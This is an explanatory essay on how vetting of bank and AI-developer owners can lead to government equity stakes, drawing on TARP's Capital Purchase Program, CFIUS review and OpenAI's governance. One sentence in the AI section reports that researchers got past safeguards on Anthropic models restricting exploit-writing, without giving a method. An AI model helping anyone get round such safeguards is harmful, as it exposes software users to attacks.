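# Government equity stakes when owner vetting keeps private capital away

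## What owner vetting and government equity stakes are

Owner vetting is the set of legal checks on who may hold a large or controlling share of a firm. Many governments vet the owners of banks, and some vet foreign buyers of firms that matter to national security. The checks keep out unsuitable owners but can also deter suitable ones. If a firm then cannot find private shareholders, the government may end up holding shares in it.

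American banks ran into this problem in the autumn of 2008. A bank with $100 billion of loans and securities might owe $92 billion to depositors and lenders. The remaining $8 billion is its equity, which belongs to shareholders. If the bank loses $5 billion on bad loans, it still owes $92 billion, so its equity falls to $3 billion. Another loss of that size would leave it unable to pay what it owes. The bank needs someone to buy new shares, because it would have to repay anything it borrowed.

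Private equity funds, which pool investors' money to buy large stakes in companies, were an obvious source of capital for banks. Mondaq's *The Fed Eases Restrictions On Private Equity Investments In Banks* (2008) identifies the "primary obstacle" as the risk that regulators would class the investor as a bank holding company, which would bring federal supervision and a possible duty to put in more money later. In autumn 2008, the US Treasury offered to buy bank shares itself. It bought preferred stock and similar securities from 707 banks through the Capital Purchase Program (CPP), part of a $700 billion crisis fund called the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP).

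This may have been substitution, meaning that government equity replaced private equity that would have come without the vetting. Or private investors might have avoided banks during a panic under any rules. The answer matters to anyone who wants to vet the owners of another industry. The current candidates are frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

### What each kind of share gives its holder

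Equity is money that a firm never has to repay. Its holders take the first losses and in return share in the profits. How much they earn and how much say they get in the firm depend on the instrument.

| Instrument | Money | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Common stock | Whatever remains after everyone else has had their due, with no ceiling | Usually votes, including votes for directors |
| Preferred stock | Usually a fixed dividend, ahead of common stock | Few or no votes |
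| Warrant | The gain if the share price rises above a price fixed now | None until the holder buys the shares |
| Golden share | Often little or nothing | A veto over named decisions, whatever fraction of the firm the government owns |

Suppose an investor has a warrant to buy shares at $10 each. If the share price reaches $16, the investor can buy at $10 and make $6 on each share. If the price stays below $10, the warrant expires worthless. Governments like to receive warrants when they rescue firms because taxpayers then get part of any recovery.

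OpenAI has something close to a golden share, although no government holds it. The terms of the company's October 2025 restructuring appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI's nonprofit parent owns a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint directors of the for-profit company. The shares also let it veto a sale of the business, a change to the company's stated mission or the creation of new shares with votes for directors. The nonprofit has these powers regardless of how much of the company it owns.

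The percentage in a headline about a government stake is therefore a poor measure of the government's power. Even shares without votes can carry influence. In its *Policy Statement on Equity Investments in Banks and Bank Holding Companies*, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, argued that a bank will listen to any very large shareholder, voting or not, because it may want more capital from that investor later and because other investors would notice if an unhappy one sold a large block.

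### How bank law vets owners

The Bank Holding Company Act, the main US statute on companies that own banks, applies to companies that control a bank. A company controls a bank if it has 25% or more of any class of the bank's voting shares, or if it controls the election of most of its directors. A company that meets neither test still has control if the Federal Reserve finds, after offering a hearing, that it exercises a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies.

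That last test depends on the facts of each case, and the Federal Reserve has explained that investment deals vary too much for rigid rules to settle every one. *Federal Reserve Policy Statement on Equity Investments in Banks* (2008), by the law firm Simpson Thacher, explains that in 2008 the Federal Reserve presumed an investor with 10% or more of the votes had a controlling influence if the bank's parent was a public company or the investor would be the largest holder. To rebut the presumption, an investor signed "passivity commitments", promising not to try to influence dividends, lending decisions, pricing, personnel or branch opening hours. It also could not use a contract to regain influence it had given up in votes, for instance through a clause that let it block the hiring of executives. The regulator counted an investor's votes as if it had already exercised any warrants it could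 exercise immediately, so holding these warrants instead of shares did not keep it below the threshold.

An investor that controls a bank becomes a bank holding company. The Federal Reserve then examines it, applies capital rules to the whole group and limits its other businesses. The investor must also support the bank with its own resources in bad times, a duty known as the "source of strength" doctrine. A private equity fund usually owns companies in many industries and has a fixed amount of money, so it can hardly accept the limits on its other businesses or the duty to support the bank. Simpson Thacher concluded that most such funds could not take control of a bank if regulators read the duty as an open-ended promise of more money.

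Congress meant the burden to be heavy. The Federal Reserve gave two purposes for the Act. The first is to ensure that whoever controls a bank has the money, competence and integrity to run it safely, and bears the consequences of running it badly. Regulators in many countries call the check on these qualities a fit-and-proper test. The second is to keep banking separate from commerce, so that an industrial company cannot steer a bank to benefit its other businesses. An investor can limit its losses by limiting its influence and becoming a passive investor, a shareholder who stays below the control threshold and does not direct the firm.

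Most investors took that option. Simpson Thacher observed that they kept their holdings under 10% because they could then have a board seat without becoming a bank holding company. The Federal Reserve also said in a later rule proposal that investors who want to avoid the duties of control typically arrange their stakes to fall outside the definition of control. This is decent evidence that the thresholds affect the size of investments. It is much weaker evidence about how much money was never invested, since a fund that decides against investing in a bank makes no filing.

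On 22 September 2008 the Federal Reserve relaxed its reading of "controlling influence". An investor with up to 24.9% of a bank's votes could now generally have one director, and an investor with under 15% of the votes could own up to a third of the bank's total equity, up from a quarter. The Federal Reserve also let minority investors press management to change strategy, dividends or personnel, as long as they did not threaten to sell their shares or start a campaign for other shareholders' votes.

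The statute's 25% threshold and the duty of support did not change. WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Issues Guidance on Noncontrolling Investments in Banking Organizations* records an expectation that new capital would follow, but establishing whether it did requires separate evidence.

### How the United States vets foreign buyers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of nine senior officials under the Treasury Secretary, has a narrower job. It considers only national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). It does not review American buyers, even unsuitable ones.

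CFIUS can review any deal that would give a foreigner control of a US business. Since a 2018 reform it can also review some smaller stakes in firms that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. For those stakes, size matters less than the rights the investor gets. Latham & Watkins' *CFIUS Key Questions Answered* (2025) lists the relevant rights: access to non-public technical information, a seat or observer role on the board, or any part in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. A foreign fund that buys shares without control or any of these rights generally falls outside the review.

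Most filings are voluntary, but filing gives firms some protection. CFIUS has little room to reopen a deal it has cleared, but it can review an unreported deal at any time, and the President can order the buyer to sell. Filing is compulsory mainly when a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in one of the sensitive firms, or when the firm makes critical technology that needs an export licence. A full review takes 45 days. An investigation can add another 45, and the President then has 15 days to decide.

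Outright refusal is rare. The Congressional Research Service counts 11 presidential prohibitions since 1990, two of which never took full effect. In 2025 CFIUS received 207 full notices and 140 short ones. It imposed conditions on 25 of the full notices, and the parties abandoned 7 deals because they could not satisfy the committee or would not accept its terms. Conditions can be extensive. When President Trump reversed an earlier order against Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, the settlement gave the US government some rights in the company.

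### Why vet the owners of an AI developer

The case for vetting owners rests on what AI models can do. In June 2026 US officials acted on concerns that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on models from Anthropic, one of the leading developers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), those safeguards restricted access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Someone at each developer decides who gets such a model and with which safeguards. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a release. An owner with the power to replace such a committee's members could change its decisions without breaking any rule about models.

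Foreign governments are the most obvious worry. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic wants to keep AI away from repressive regimes but is partly owned by Abu Dhabi. A legislature could also borrow reasons from bank law. An AI accident might cost far more than the developer is worth, and an owner who had pushed for speed would then keep the past profits while the public paid most of the cost. An owner that sells chips or cloud computing might steer the developer to suit its main business.

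None of these reasons is decisive. A legislature can regulate what developers do, such as releasing dangerous models, whoever owns them. Vetting adds most where regulators cannot easily see or judge that conduct, which is largely true of frontier AI now but may change as testing improves. The argument also applies only to owners with influence, so it gives little reason to vet a pension fund with 2% of the shares.

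The United States does not require owners of frontier AI developers to pass a fit-and-proper test. Antitrust and securities law apply as they do to any large company. CFIUS covers foreign investors and asks the parties to a deal to mention any AI research, including research that is not central to the business. The June 2026 executive order on advanced AI set up a voluntary review of models before release and, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes, expressly creates no licensing requirement. State laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

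New York comes closest to an ownership rule. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must file a statement with a state office. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office has already opened registration. The statute's section on the statement, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires a private company to name everyone who owns 5% or more or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company has to name only owners of 50% or more, and often there will be none. Federal securities law already makes most holders above 5% of a listed company identify themselves. The New York section gives the office no power to reject an owner, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

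OpenAI has extra obligations because a charity controls it. Under a California memorandum, its nonprofit must give the state's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a similar promise to give advance notice of significant governance changes. The California memorandum does not expressly let the attorney general refuse a new owner, although the attorney general keeps the general powers of a charity regulator.

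Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that OpenAI gave Microsoft a 27% stake in October 2025. Under bank law, holding 27% of a bank's votes counts as control. But only the nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors, so an examiner applying bank law to OpenAI would first have to decide whether Microsoft's shares count as voting shares. If they do not, the stake is below the one-third ceiling of 2008, and the examiner would then consider the rest of the relationship, including Microsoft's role as a major supplier of computing power to OpenAI.

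### The state as regulator, customer and shareholder

A government can be a firm's regulator, customer or shareholder, and its power over the firm has a different source in each role.

A regulator's power comes from statute. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown called the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted a group of trusted partners from the requirement for one of the models. The government could issue the order without owning shares in Anthropic, but it had to name a legal basis, and a customer of Anthropic soon went to court to argue that the department had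 exceeded its authority.

The order may also affect who can invest. It relied partly on a section of export law about emerging technologies, and Linklaters' *“Emerging and Foundational Technologies” Update* explains that technologies controlled under that section can count as critical technologies for CFIUS. If AI models are permanently controlled under that section, more foreign investors in AI developers will have to file with CFIUS. A letter to a single company may not be enough to cause this.

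As a customer, the state can take its money elsewhere, like any large buyer. A firm can in principle refuse its terms and live without the contract, but the state also writes the rules the firm must follow. *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing treats clashes with the US government as a risk to its business beyond federal contracts.

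A shareholder's power comes from its shares and any agreement that accompanies them. A government with voting shares can back a director or oppose a merger without passing a new statute each time. It also gains when the firm's value rises, which a regulator should not. Government stakes in frontier AI firms were still a proposal in July 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had offered the government a stake, while Anthropic apparently had not.

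One government can hold all of these positions at once. In banking, the Federal Reserve has long restricted business dealings between a bank and its supposedly passive investors, because a major customer, supplier or lender can get its way by threatening to leave, especially if it also has a large block of votes. A government with shares in an AI developer, contracts with it and authority over its exports would have even more leverage. A regulator can hold a private investor to its commitments to stay passive, but a government that promises not to vote its shares would still be the regulator.

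## How vetting owners could lead to state ownership

Vetting owners is normally an alternative to state ownership, because a government that can turn away a bad owner has less need to own the firm itself. To manage foreign involvement in defence, water and energy, some countries kept shares in public hands, some banned foreign owners, and a few assessed each foreign investor (Eichenauer, Köppl and Köppl-Turyna, 2025, *Investment Screening and Venture Capital*). Pandya (2026), in *A Controlling Interest*, argues that reviews of foreign investment already amount to government control, because officials can attach conditions about how a firm is run.

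Vetting can still end in state ownership if five things happen in turn:

1. Vetting makes an investment costlier or riskier.
2. Some investors withdraw.
3. The firm cannot cover the missing money in another way.
4. The government judges the firm too important to fail or shrink.
5. The government buys shares, when it could have lent to the firm or bought its products.

If any step fails, the government does not become a shareholder by this path.

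### Why investors withdraw

Part of the cost is legal fees, which a 2018 French government assessment, cited by Eichenauer and Wang (2024) in *Mild Deglobalization*, put at about 3.5% to 4% of a deal's value. Investors also face uncertainty, because the criteria are broad and governments publish little about past decisions. EU governments that reported figures for 2020 received almost 1,800 requests for approval, and about four-fifths did not need a formal review. Investors must also consider that a future buyer may need approval when they sell.

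Eichenauer and Wang measured how screening affected cross-border acquisitions in 43 countries between 2007 and 2022. They compared sectors that a country had begun to screen with its other sectors and with the same sectors abroad. Screening cut the number of deals by 11.7% to 16.0%. Deals within the EU and its free-trade partners, most of which are exempt, did not fall, which is good evidence that screening caused the drop. The effect faded after two years, but the lost deals did not come back. Purchases of less than half a firm fell, while purchases of larger stakes rose.

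Eichenauer and colleagues estimate that without screening, investors would have made about 2,000 more cross-border venture capital deals in Europe than the 7,200 they made in screened sectors. That is a loss of roughly 22%. Governments blocked very few deals, so most of the loss probably came from investors who gave up or never applied. Neither study can separate harmless investors from those the government meant to deter.

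Firms that get fewer foreign deals may still raise as much money from domestic investors, though perhaps at a worse price. When the United States extended CFIUS's powers in 2007, the affected listed firms lost between $24.9 billion and $47.9 billion in market value over three days, according to SMU's *Financial Protectionism Deters Investment and Costs Shareholders* (2018). Existing shareholders bore that loss, so it is weak evidence that any firm ran short of cash.

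### A worked example

Suppose a firm worth $40 billion needs $10 billion of new equity. Passive investors offer $6 billion. Investors who want stakes large enough to need approval offer another $8 billion. Without vetting, the firm has offers of $14 billion, $4 billion more than it needs.

Suppose vetting drives away 60% of the money that needs approval, or $4.8 billion. The firm is left with $9.2 billion, which is $0.8 billion short of the $10 billion it needs. It is worth $50 billion once it has raised the full amount, so a government that supplies the missing $0.8 billion owns 1.6% of it.

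| Share of the $8 billion that withdraws | Total on offer | Shortfall | Government's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | $12.7 billion | None | None |
| 22% | $12.2 billion | None | None |
| 50% | $10 billion | None | None |
| 60% | $9.2 billion | $0.8 billion | 1.6% |
| 100% | $6 billion | $4 billion | 8% |

The firm falls short only if vetting drives away more than half of the money subject to it. The two European studies found losses of at most about 22% of deals, which would leave this firm with plenty of investors. But those studies count deals, not dollars, and bank control rules are much harsher on a private equity fund than a foreign investment review is on most buyers. Vetting is most likely to cause a shortfall when a firm has few investors to spare.

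The government's stake also depends heavily on the firm's value. If the firm were worth only $4 billion before it raised the $10 billion, covering a $4 billion shortfall would give the government a 29% stake.

One way the firm could avoid a government shareholder is to cut its share price. If it sells shares as though it were worth $36 billion, $10 billion buys 21.7% of the firm instead of 20%. The discount may attract another $0.8 billion from passive investors, but it lowers the value of existing shareholders' part of the $50 billion firm from $40 billion to about $39.1 billion. It also reduces the most a passive investor can put in, because each dollar buys a larger percentage. If the control threshold is 10%, that limit falls from just under $5 billion to just under $4.6 billion.

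Non-voting stock may bring back the investors who withdrew, if the law allows it. A third of this firm is almost $17 billion, so under the one-third ceiling that the Federal Reserve set for banks in 2008, a single investor could supply the whole $8 billion, mostly in non-voting shares. The Federal Reserve counted shares as voting if the holder could convert them at will. It was more lenient about shares that gained votes only after the investor had sold them, for instance to the public or in small lots, which gave investors a way to exit. Buyers will probably still want a discount for giving up votes.

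Borrowing $0.8 billion at 8% would cost $64 million a year, which a firm with steady income can afford. A loan would not help a bank that has losses to absorb, and a firm with heavy debts may find no lender at any interest rate. Myers (1976) showed why in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*. As a firm promises more to its creditors, its shareholders will more often do better by abandoning a good investment, so the promise is worth less.

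Finally, the firm could spend less. Many firms could cut $0.8 billion from a $10 billion plan without much harm. The same shortfall has larger effects for a bank, because one that holds $8 of equity for every $100 of assets would have to shed $10 billion of loans and securities to make up for the missing equity.

### Why a government would step in and buy shares

A government has an economic reason to care about that shrinkage if it hurts people outside the bank. In Philippon and Schnabl's model in *Efficient Recapitalization* (2013), a bank that stops lending reduces household incomes, so more households default on their debts to other banks, which then cut their own lending. The first bank's owners have no reason to take this damage into account. In other industries, the government's reason is often security. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington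 think tank CSIS, attributes the recent US stakes in chips, minerals and nuclear energy mainly to a wish to depend less on China.

Even a firm that matters this much may not need a government shareholder. Datta argues in *Evaluating a new tool* that a government should hesitate to buy shares wherever loans, purchase commitments or tax credits could work instead. Shares suit a firm that will earn nothing for years and so cannot pay interest. They also give taxpayers part of the gains, whereas a lender risks the whole loan and can earn only interest. Warrants can also give taxpayers a share of the gains. When the US government rescued Chrysler with loan support in 1980, it took warrants and made about $300 million on them.

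Philippon and Schnabl give another reason for a government to buy equity when it cannot tell which banks need help. Healthy banks will accept a cheap guarantee or sell bad assets at a generous price, but they are less keen to give up part of their future profits. An offer to buy equity therefore attracts fewer banks that could manage alone. In their model, preferred stock with warrants works best.

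### Other reasons private money stays away

A firm can fail to raise equity for reasons unrelated to vetting, the simplest being that investors don't know how large its losses will be. Suppose a bank has $8 billion of equity and holds mortgages that may lose $2 billion or $12 billion. An investor who buys today could lose everything, so there is good reason to wait a few months until more is known. Changing the ownership rules would not make the mortgages easier to value.

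Debt overhang can stop investment even when everyone knows the odds. Suppose a firm owes $100 million, and its assets will be worth either $130 million or $50 million, with equal chances. A new project costs $20 million, which shareholders must put up, and is certain to return $25 million. In the good case, shareholders collect the full $25 million. In the bad case, creditors take it, because the firm still cannot repay them in full. On average, shareholders gain $12.5 million, and creditors gain the other $12.5 million. Nobody wants to buy the shares that would fund the project, even though it returns more than it costs, because shareholders would put in $20 million and expect only $12.5 million back.

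Creditors could in principle accept less than they are owed to get the project started, but Philippon and Schnabl assume that a bank's creditors are too numerous and scattered to arrange this. Shareholders also have little reason to pay down the debt themselves. *The Leverage Ratchet Effect* shows that buying back debt makes the remaining debt safer and raises its price, which moves wealth from shareholders to creditors. A government that puts in equity also subsidises the creditors, but in Philippon and Schnabl's model it can still profit if the rescue helps the other banks enough.

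Investors may also distrust any firm that sells shares. *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (Myers and Majluf, 1984) describes a firm whose existing business is equally likely to be worth 150 or 50, and only its managers know which. The firm needs to raise 100 for a project that would add net value of 20 in the good case and 10 in the bad one. If it sold shares in both cases, investors would pay a price based on the average. In the good case, the old shareholders would then end up with about 144, less than the 150 they have if the firm does nothing. Managers who know the firm is good therefore refuse to sell, and investors treat a share sale as bad news. The good firm passes up a profitable project unless it has cash or can borrow safely.

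Vetting could make this distrust worse, because the investors most likely to need approval are those taking large stakes, who can often inspect the firm's books before paying.

Sometimes an investment would lose money for its owners but benefit the country as a whole. A mine might cost $1 billion and earn its owners $900 million, while saving the country's manufacturers $300 million by protecting them from a foreign supplier's embargo. No investor would fund that mine for profit. CSIS similarly argues that private firms in some industries cannot compete with foreign rivals whose governments absorb their losses. Buying shares at the market price does not remove that disadvantage. Datta points out that $8.9 billion of government equity in Intel would not address the extra cost of building chip factories in the United States, which requires a subsidy.

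### Four routes to a state stake

Vetting causes government capital to replace private capital only if private investors would have bought the shares had there been no vetting. A government can also end up with the same shares in other ways.

A backstop is a promise to supply capital only if private investors do not. In the worked example, the government might promise up to $2 billion before the sale. Investors who had feared a failed sale may then come forward, leaving the government with nothing to buy. If it does have to buy, either vetting or panic may have caused the shortfall. The promise can also backfire if investors hold out for the terms the government would get.

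Vetting can also lead directly to state power over a firm when a private buyer has the money, because the government can ask for rights in the firm as a condition of approving the deal. Datta describes how the US government obtained its golden share in U.S. Steel during the CFIUS review of Nippon Steel's purchase. The share lets the government veto cuts to planned investment and the moving of jobs, but gives it no economic stake.

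In the fourth route, the government demands shares from a firm that has other funding. Datta judged that Intel "can easily raise equity in private markets", yet the government took shares in exchange for grants. The Financial Times' *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* reports that Intel shareholders have since sued, claiming that the government had no right to demand the shares. Some proposals for AI companies would also demand equity. The Congressional Research Service describes a bill that would make companies transfer equity to the government, with votes and board seats, and discusses such stakes as a way to share the wealth AI creates.

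A firm may even volunteer to give the government equity, as OpenAI reportedly did. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Such an offer may earn goodwill, but it does not cover a funding shortfall.

### How to tell whether vetting was the cause

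If vetting keeps capital away, relaxing it should bring capital back. In the worked example, that money would come from investors who had needed approval. Passive investors never faced the rules, so a rise in their money would suggest another cause, such as better news about losses. The relaxation also has to change the specific rule that deterred investors. Raising the voting threshold, for example, does little for a fund that fears a duty to support the bank. The US relaxation of September 2008 is a natural place to apply this test, although it came during a panic.

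If vetting is what keeps capital away, similar firms that face no vetting should find funding. Eichenauer and Wang's comparison with exempt European investors is a good model, because vetted and exempt investors faced the same economy. A comparison between firms also needs to match their debts and likely losses. If unvetted firms with the same troubles also fail to raise money, vetting is probably not the main obstacle. The comparison can also overstate vetting's effect, because money that leaves vetted firms may go to unvetted ones, making the gap between them larger than the amount that vetting drove away.

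If a government is filling a gap in private capital, it should invest after investors withdraw or officials refuse them. A stake taken while private offers are still open suggests that the government demanded it or set it as a condition. The order of events is weak evidence on its own, because investors fleeing a panic also leave before the rescue. Sancho (2026), writing for the monitoring group Global Trade Alert, found that state equity stakes around the world jumped in 2009 with European bank restructuring, in 2019 with South African bailouts and in 2020 with the pandemic. Vetting rules rarely change that fast, so they are unlikely to have created the sudden need for capital, though they may have stopped private investors from meeting it. The rise in stakes in 2025 came without an economic crisis, so a sudden shortage of private capital is a less likely explanation for it.

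## How the Capital Purchase Program put government equity into banks

In September 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the US Treasury published a three-page request for $700 billion to buy mortgages and related securities that banks were struggling to sell. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told Congress that the government would later resell what it bought. Within four weeks, the Treasury was offering to buy equity in banks instead (Lawson and Kulam 2021, *US Capital Purchase Program*).

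The House of Representatives rejected the plan on 29 September, and the S&P 500 share index fell 8.8%. Paulson's aides then concluded privately that the government would probably have to put capital into banks directly. Paulson agreed and told President Bush. Congress passed a revised bill on 3 October, and on 8 October Paulson first said publicly that the new law allowed him to inject capital.

The Act's definition of a "troubled asset" made the switch possible. According to CBO (2024), Congress's budget office, the definition covers mortgages and related securities. It also covers any other financial instrument that the Treasury Secretary thinks the government must buy to keep markets stable, once he has consulted the chairman of the Federal Reserve and notified Congress. Bank shares are financial instruments, so Paulson did not need a new law to buy them.

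Officials later explained that valuing the banks' bad assets would have taken too long, and that $700 billion would not have bought enough of them. Another problem is that buying assets adds to a bank's equity only if the Treasury overpays. Suppose a bank records mortgages at $10 billion when they are worth $7 billion. If the Treasury pays $7 billion, the bank has to take a $3 billion loss, and its equity falls. If the Treasury instead buys $1 billion of new shares, the bank's equity rises by $1 billion whatever its mortgages are worth.

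### Nine banks at one meeting

The Treasury announced the Capital Purchase Program on 14 October 2008, with up to $250 billion to spend. The afternoon before, Paulson and other senior officials had called in the heads of nine large banks, which together held about 55% of US banking assets, and told them to accept capital "for the good of the country". All nine agreed in less than four hours. They took $125 billion in total. Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo took $25 billion each, Bank of America took $15 billion, and Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch took $10 billion each. Bank of New York Mellon took $3 billion and State Street took $2 billion.

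The programme was officially voluntary. Paulson later said that, if necessary, officials would have made clear to the nine banks that they had no choice. Officials wanted the banks to act together because a bank that took government money alone would have looked weak, and its lenders might have pulled their money. The Treasury called all nine healthy, though some officials privately had doubts.

About three-fifths of the programme's money went to banks that had not asked for it. Two of them had just found large private investors. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, agreed in September to put $5 billion into Goldman Sachs, and the Japanese bank Mitsubishi agreed to put $9 billion into Morgan Stanley. The programme's $205 billion total is therefore a poor measure of how much private capital was missing.

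Other banks had to apply through their main federal regulator. Regulators rate banks from 1 (best) to 5, and they encouraged those rated 4 or 5 to withdraw. Foreign-controlled banks could not apply. *The politics of bailouts* cites a count of 537 eligible listed firms, 80% of which applied. The Treasury opened the programme to unlisted banks in November 2008 and to mutual banks, which belong to their depositors, in April 2009. The Government Accountability Office's audit, *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), found that about half of the recipients it reviewed were small. But 25 of the largest firms received almost 90% of the money.

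### The terms

Every listed bank got the same contract, and the Treasury would not negotiate. The size of each investment depended on the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. The table shows the main financial terms for a listed bank that has $10 billion of risk-weighted assets and takes the maximum investment.

| Term | Rule | This bank |
|---|---|---|
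| Investment | 1% to 3% of risk-weighted assets, and never more than $25 billion | $300 million (the minimum is $100 million) |
| Dividend for the first five years | 5% a year | $15 million a year |
| Dividend after five years | 9% a year | $27 million a year |
| Warrants | Cover common stock worth 15% of the investment | $45 million of stock |

The Treasury received preferred stock without ordinary voting rights. It could vote only on a few matters that threatened its position, such as a new class of shares that would rank ahead of it or a merger that affected its rights. It also promised not to vote any common stock it bought by exercising its warrants. If a bank missed six quarterly dividends, the Treasury could appoint two directors.

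Several terms limited banks' ability to pay out money they might need to repay the government. For three years, a listed bank needed the Treasury's consent to raise its common dividend or, with some exceptions, to buy back its shares. Limits on pay initially covered a bank's five top executives and mainly restricted large payments to them when they left. Congress tightened the pay limits in February 2009.

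In *Legal Analysis of the Investments by the U.S. Department of the Treasury*, Massad (2009) compared the contract with private deals and with the British government's bank investments of the same period, and concluded that the Treasury had chosen to be a passive investor. Britain obtained the right to name directors, banned all common dividends and required its banks to lend. The American contract did not require banks to lend, or even to report how they used the money.

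An unusual clause let the Treasury amend the agreement on its own if a new federal law required it. Congress could therefore change the terms after the banks had taken the money, whereas a private investor in preferred stock is bound by the contract it signed.

Congress soon changed the repayment rules too, this time in the banks' favour. Under the original contract, a bank that wanted to repay within three years had to use money from selling new shares, and the sale had to raise at least 25% of the Treasury's investment. The bank in the table would have had to sell at least $75 million of stock. The February 2009 law let banks repay from any source once their regulators were satisfied. They could leave sooner, but they no longer had to replace government capital with private capital first.

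### What the warrants could earn

The table's $45 million is the value of the stock that the warrants cover, not the value of the warrants. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress created to oversee the bailout, explains the formula in *Valuing Treasury's Acquisitions* (2009). The price at which the Treasury could buy the stock was its average over the 20 trading days before the Treasury selected the bank, and the number of shares was 15% of the investment divided by that price.

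If the bank's average share price was $20, the Treasury can buy 2.25 million shares at that price at any time in the next ten years. If the price reaches $30, the warrants are worth at least $22.5 million.

If the bank repays after three years, with its shares at $30, the Treasury will have collected $45 million in dividends and will make another $22.5 million on the warrants, a return of about 7.3% a year on its $300 million. If the bank had meanwhile sold $300 million of suitable new stock to private investors, the contract would have rewarded it by halving the number of warrants, cutting the Treasury's gain on them to $11.25 million.

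Unlisted banks had no market share price, so they gave the Treasury warrants for extra preferred stock equal to 5% of its investment. The Treasury exercised these warrants immediately for a token sum. On a $300 million investment, it received another $15 million of preferred stock paying a 9% dividend, or $1.35 million a year.

### What the Treasury paid out and recovered

The Treasury invested $204.9 billion in 707 institutions. By September 2021 it had recovered $226.8 billion, according to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2021), a surplus of almost $21.9 billion. Repayments and sales of the original investments brought in $199.7 billion. Dividends and interest added $12.2 billion, warrants $8.1 billion and other gains $6.9 billion. This income totals about $27.1 billion, which is sometimes given as the programme's profit, but that figure leaves out $5.2 billion of write-offs and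 losses on sales.

A little of the recovered money came from elsewhere in the government. Banks moved about $2.2 billion of the government's investments in them into a separate federal fund for small-business lending, and a few hundred million dollars into a programme for banks in poorer areas.

The largest banks left the program first. Five of the original nine repaid in June 2009, after the Federal Reserve tested whether large banks could survive a deeper recession. Citigroup, the last of the nine, left in December 2010. By then the Treasury had recovered over 84% of the capital. Small banks struggled more. The number of institutions that missed a payment rose from 8 in February 2009 to 123 in August 2010. Of the 707 recipients, 34 went into bankruptcy or receivership.

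The last investment from the wider crisis fund was repaid in September 2023. CBO put the Capital Purchase Program's final gain at $16 billion in present value, which allows for the time the Treasury waited for its money. The fund as a whole cost $31 billion, mainly because of grants to prevent foreclosures and the rescues of carmakers and the insurer AIG.

### Why a surplus does not show that the price was fair

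The Treasury can get back more than it invested in a bank and still have paid too much. Suppose the bank in the table pays the Treasury $15 million a year for five years and then returns the $300 million. The Treasury earns a $75 million surplus. But if private investors would have demanded 10% a year for the same risk, they would have paid only about $243 million for those payments. By paying $300 million, the Treasury gave the bank a subsidy of about $57 million, minus the value of the warrants.

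The Congressional Oversight Panel hired a valuation firm to make this kind of comparison for the largest investments. The firm estimated what the securities would have sold for just after the Treasury announced each deal.

| Bank | Treasury paid | Estimated value | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bancorp | $6.6 billion | $6.3 billion | 5% |
| Wells Fargo | $25.0 billion | $23.2 billion | 7% |
| Bank of America | $15.0 billion | $12.5 billion | 17% |
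| JPMorgan Chase | $25.0 billion | $20.6 billion | 18% |
| Goldman Sachs | $10.0 billion | $7.5 billion | 25% |
| PNC | $7.6 billion | $5.5 billion | 27% |
| Citigroup | $25.0 billion | $15.5 billion | 38% |
| Morgan Stanley | $10.0 billion | $5.8 billion | 42% |

For every $100 it put into these eight banks, the Treasury received securities worth about $78. The Congressional Oversight Panel applied the same rate to the programme's 311 other transactions up to January 2009, which gives a total subsidy of about $43 billion on $194 billion invested. The Panel's better-known figure of $78 billion also includes AIG and a second rescue of Citigroup.

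The table also shows that giving every bank the same terms gave weak banks the largest subsidies. A strong bank could have raised money privately at not much more than 5%, while a weak one would have had to pay far more. Massad points out that uniform terms also had advantages, because they let the Treasury invest quickly and avoid telling the market which banks it thought were weak.

The banks' right to repay at face value accounts for almost half of the subsidy. A bank that recovers can raise cheaper money and repay the Treasury's $300 million, so the Treasury loses its best investments early and is left with the banks that keep struggling. Buffett protected himself against this with a charge for early repayment. His Goldman Sachs investment also paid 10% a year and came with warrants on stock worth as much as the investment itself. The valuation firm estimated that he received $110 of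 securities for every $100 he invested. Private investors could overpay too, since Mitsubishi received only $91 for every $100 it invested in Morgan Stanley.

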